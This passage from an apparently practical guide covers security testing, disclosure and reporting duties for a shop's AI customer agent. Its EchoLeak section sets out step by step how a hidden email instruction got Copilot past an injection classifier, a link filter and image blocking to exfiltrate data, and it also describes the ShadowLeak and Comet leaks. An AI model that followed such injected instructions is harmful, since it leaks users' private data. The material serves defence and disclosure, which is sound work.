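- the original attacks and a few variants of each;
- the canaries, test accounts and scripts that detect a leak or a refund;
- direct checks on every permission that a closed finding relies on;
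- ordinary customer questions, with the minimum share the agent must answer;
- the expected result of each test, and the name of the person to call if it fails.

The shop should store the attacks as carefully as passwords, because they may work on other companies' agents.

The permission checks take seconds and can run before every release. Tests that attack the model must be repeated, and they should also run on a schedule because a provider can change its model without notice. Suppose the shop relies on a filter to block one attack and sends that attack ten times a night, which costs about $2. If the attack's success rate jumps back to 30%, one night's runs have a 97% chance of catching it. They have only a 40% chance of catching a rise to 5%, but the results accumulate. After 30 clean nights on an unchanged configuration, the shop would have 300 runs, which is enough evidence that the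 attack's success rate is below 1%.

Regression tests become less informative as engineers adjust the agent to pass them. The assessor can withhold some attacks until the next visit, and someone has to add new ones. Trail of Bits advises companies to build a library of injection techniques, including multi-step attacks, and run it regularly.

#### Annual, quarterly or after a change

Many clients would rather have a fixed cycle because it is easy to budget for and easy to write into a contract. The trouble is that agents don't change on a schedule. Suppose changes that matter arrive at random, once every two months on average, and the client commissions an assessment every T months. The share of the time for which the latest report still describes the live agent is

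(1 − e^(−T/2)) / (T/2)

The report is accurate 17% of the time with annual assessments and 52% of the time with quarterly ones, which cost up to four times as much. Testing after every important change would work better than either schedule.

Testing only after changes depends on somebody noticing the change, and a product manager may decide that a new tool is too minor to count. Attackers also improve even when the agent hasn't changed. A sensible schedule for a shop of this size would be regression tests after every change, a short outside test whenever the agent gains a tool, a permission or a data source, and a full assessment with new attacks once a year. A company whose agent moves large sums or changes every week has a better case for quarterly assessments.

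### Reporting a flaw in someone else's product

Suppose the retest shows that the shipping partner's tool returns one company's delivery notes to another. The shop can stop using those notes, but only the partner can repair the tool, and the partner's other customers are at risk too.

The usual approach is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately, allows time for a fix, and publishes afterwards. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a supplier receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it confirms the flaw and develops a fix. A supplier doesn't have to follow either standard unless a law or contract requires it, so the shop could add both to its contract with the partner.

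The client and the assessor should agree before testing who will report flaws in third-party tools. An assessor bound to secrecy might find the same faulty tool at three clients and be unable to warn anyone else. The contract can allow the assessor to report the flaw to the tool's supplier without naming the client. The report should include the affected version, the evidence, the likely harm and a proposed publication date. For ordinary software, researchers often give the supplier 90 days before publishing. If the supplier doesn't reply, a national computer emergency response team can often act as a go-between.

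Disclosure is harder to coordinate when several companies share a weakness. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points to Vultron, a formal protocol for disclosures that involve many suppliers, but notes that the existing system has no precedent for many flaws specific to machine learning. If a hostile result from the shipping partner triggers a refund, the partner, the model provider and the shop can each say that another should fix the weakness. The shop should report it to both suppliers and repair its own part without waiting for them.

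Some suppliers will reject the report. The security firm LayerX told Perplexity in August 2025 that a malicious link could make Comet send out a user's emails and calendar data. Perplexity reportedly replied that it saw no security impact and marked the report "not applicable" (PPC Land). It helps to read the supplier's policy first. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that they cover model flaws less consistently. It puts the rate at which prompt injection is in scope at 71%, compared with 90% for model extraction (copying a model by querying it). If the policy excludes prompt injection, the shop can describe the data leak instead, since most suppliers would accept that as a security problem whatever its cause.

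### EchoLeak and the CVE system

A CVE identifier is a public reference number for a flaw, which lets suppliers, customers and researchers confirm they are discussing the same one. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, vulnerability coordinators and bug bounty providers can assign these numbers. Suppliers such as Microsoft also assign them for their own products.

The disclosure system works well when a flaw has a clear location. In August 2026, for example, Amazon published CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in a package of tools for agents. A crafted prompt could pass a setting through one tool to another and skip the human consent step. According to the record at GCVE, a public vulnerability database, users should upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later, and an assessor can check the version in a minute.

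EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is much harder to locate. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the account by its discoverers at the firm Aim Security. An outsider sent an employee an email, and when the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its hidden instructions. The attack had to get past four obstacles:

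1. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the attacker had phrased them as a request to the human reader.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed links in a less common format.
3. The user would have had to click the link, so the attacker made it an image address, which the screen loads automatically.
4. The browser blocked images from unknown sites, so the attacker sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

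The image request carried the stolen data in its URL. The flaw was not in any single line of code. Microsoft could have stopped this version of the attack at several points, and fixing only one might have left the others open to a different attack.

Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025. Microsoft finished its repair in May and published the details and the CVE number on 11 June. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral count this as a success for coordinated disclosure, which seems fair, although the repair took about four months, during which Copilot's users didn't know about the risk. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack on customers.

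Such a flaw fits awkwardly in a CVE record. The copy at GCVE (2025) has a dash in place of a version number, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers can't choose a version. That copy classes the flaw as general injection, while an older one in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) classes it as command injection. Neither uses the entry for prompt injection, which has been in the standard list of weakness types since 2024, according to the entry's history at CIRCL.

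EchoLeak's severity is also in dispute. Microsoft scored it 9.3 on the previous version of CVSS, while the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5. Both scores reflect that it was easy to exploit and exposed a lot of data, but Microsoft's is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and some loss of integrity. The shop's assessor faced a similar choice when deciding where the agent ended for F1.

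NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally describe applications and frameworks, and that a model's susceptibility to hostile input is a statistical property that application designers have to manage. This is a sensible rule for deciding who must act. EchoLeak still qualifies for a CVE number under it, because Copilot is an application and Microsoft could change the system around the model. But suppliers might use the rule to dismiss every injection as the model's fault. It helps to ask whether someone other than the model's maker could have prevented the harm, as the shop could have with F1. F1 doesn't need a CVE number, because nobody else runs the shop's agent.

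A client's main problem with hosted products is that it can't verify the repair. It has no version to check, and its own logs may not help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, in which the stolen data left from the supplier's servers, so logs on the user's computer might have shown nothing. The client can ask the supplier what it changed and, with permission, try the published attack on its own account with canaries.

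### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software on the EU market, to report two things. One is an actively exploited vulnerability in their product, and the other is a severe incident that affects the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines, which start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

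| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | One month |

Manufacturers file reports through a single platform set up by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to Constantin. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market, although most of the Act's other rules apply only from December 2027.

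An assessor's finding doesn't normally trigger a report, because a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if attackers have used it in a real attack. According to TechTarget, flaws patched before anyone exploits them are excluded. EchoLeak would probably not have qualified, since Microsoft knew of no attacks.

The Commission places the reporting duty on manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that "all entities" must now report. Using an agent to answer its own customers doesn't make the shop a manufacturer, but selling the agent to other shops in the EU could. The rules are less clear for an agent that runs entirely on its supplier's servers, and the supplier needs legal advice. The shop may have separate duties under data protection law if customers' records leak.

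The Act can still affect the shop through its suppliers. Suppose the assessor finds signs in the logs that a real attacker has used a flaw in the shipping partner's software. If the shop tells the partner, and the partner counts as a manufacturer, the 24-hour reporting period may begin. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that a customer's complaint or a media report can also start this period, and that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product. The shop should therefore send such evidence to the partner's security contact immediately, with the time of each event, instead of saving it for the final report.

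### What outsiders may see

Large customers, insurers and prospective buyers often ask for proof that someone has tested an agent. The company that runs the agent can offer three kinds of document.

| Document | What a reader can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | The evidence, the failed attacks and the untested paths | It would help an attacker if it leaked |
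| Summary | The scope, the number and severity of findings, and which remain open | The company may choose what to include |
| Attestation | That a named assessor tested a stated system on certain dates | The reader can't tell what the assessor found |

The titles of these documents can mislead. Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform lets companies build their own agents, offers customers a *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026) that is an attestation by the table's definitions. Its listing states that the document "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings" and is meant only to describe the tests and their scope. Salesforce says it tracks and resolves what testers find under its own policy, and refers readers to its SOC 2 report for an outside view of that process. The listing gives a start date of 30 October 2026 and no end date.

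Salesforce has good reasons to withhold the details, since a list of weaknesses in a widely used platform would help attackers, and it is open about what the document leaves out. But a buyer can't tell from such a document whether the testers found one minor flaw or twenty serious ones. The SOC 2 report can usefully show that Salesforce has a working repair process, but it doesn't show whether a particular repair works. A test of the platform also can't cover the tools and permissions that each customer adds to its own agents.

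A buyer should ask the following about any summary or attestation:

- Who carried out the test, who paid, and did the same firm make the repairs?
- Which model version, tools and permissions did the testers use, and what has changed since?
- Did they attempt indirect prompt injection, and through which inputs?
- Which attack paths did they leave untested?
- How many times did they repeat each attack, and could they revise it after a failure?
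- How many findings were there at each level of severity, and how many are still open?
- Who retested the repairs, and did they try variants?
- Which settings does the buyer control, and did the test cover the settings the buyer will use?
- What would make the vendor withdraw or replace the document?

A vendor can answer all of these questions without revealing a working attack. The number of findings can mislead, because a thorough assessor finds more than a careless one, and a report with no findings may reflect a narrow scope. If the vendor won't answer, the buyer can ask permission to test its own set-up before giving the agent access to real customers' data.
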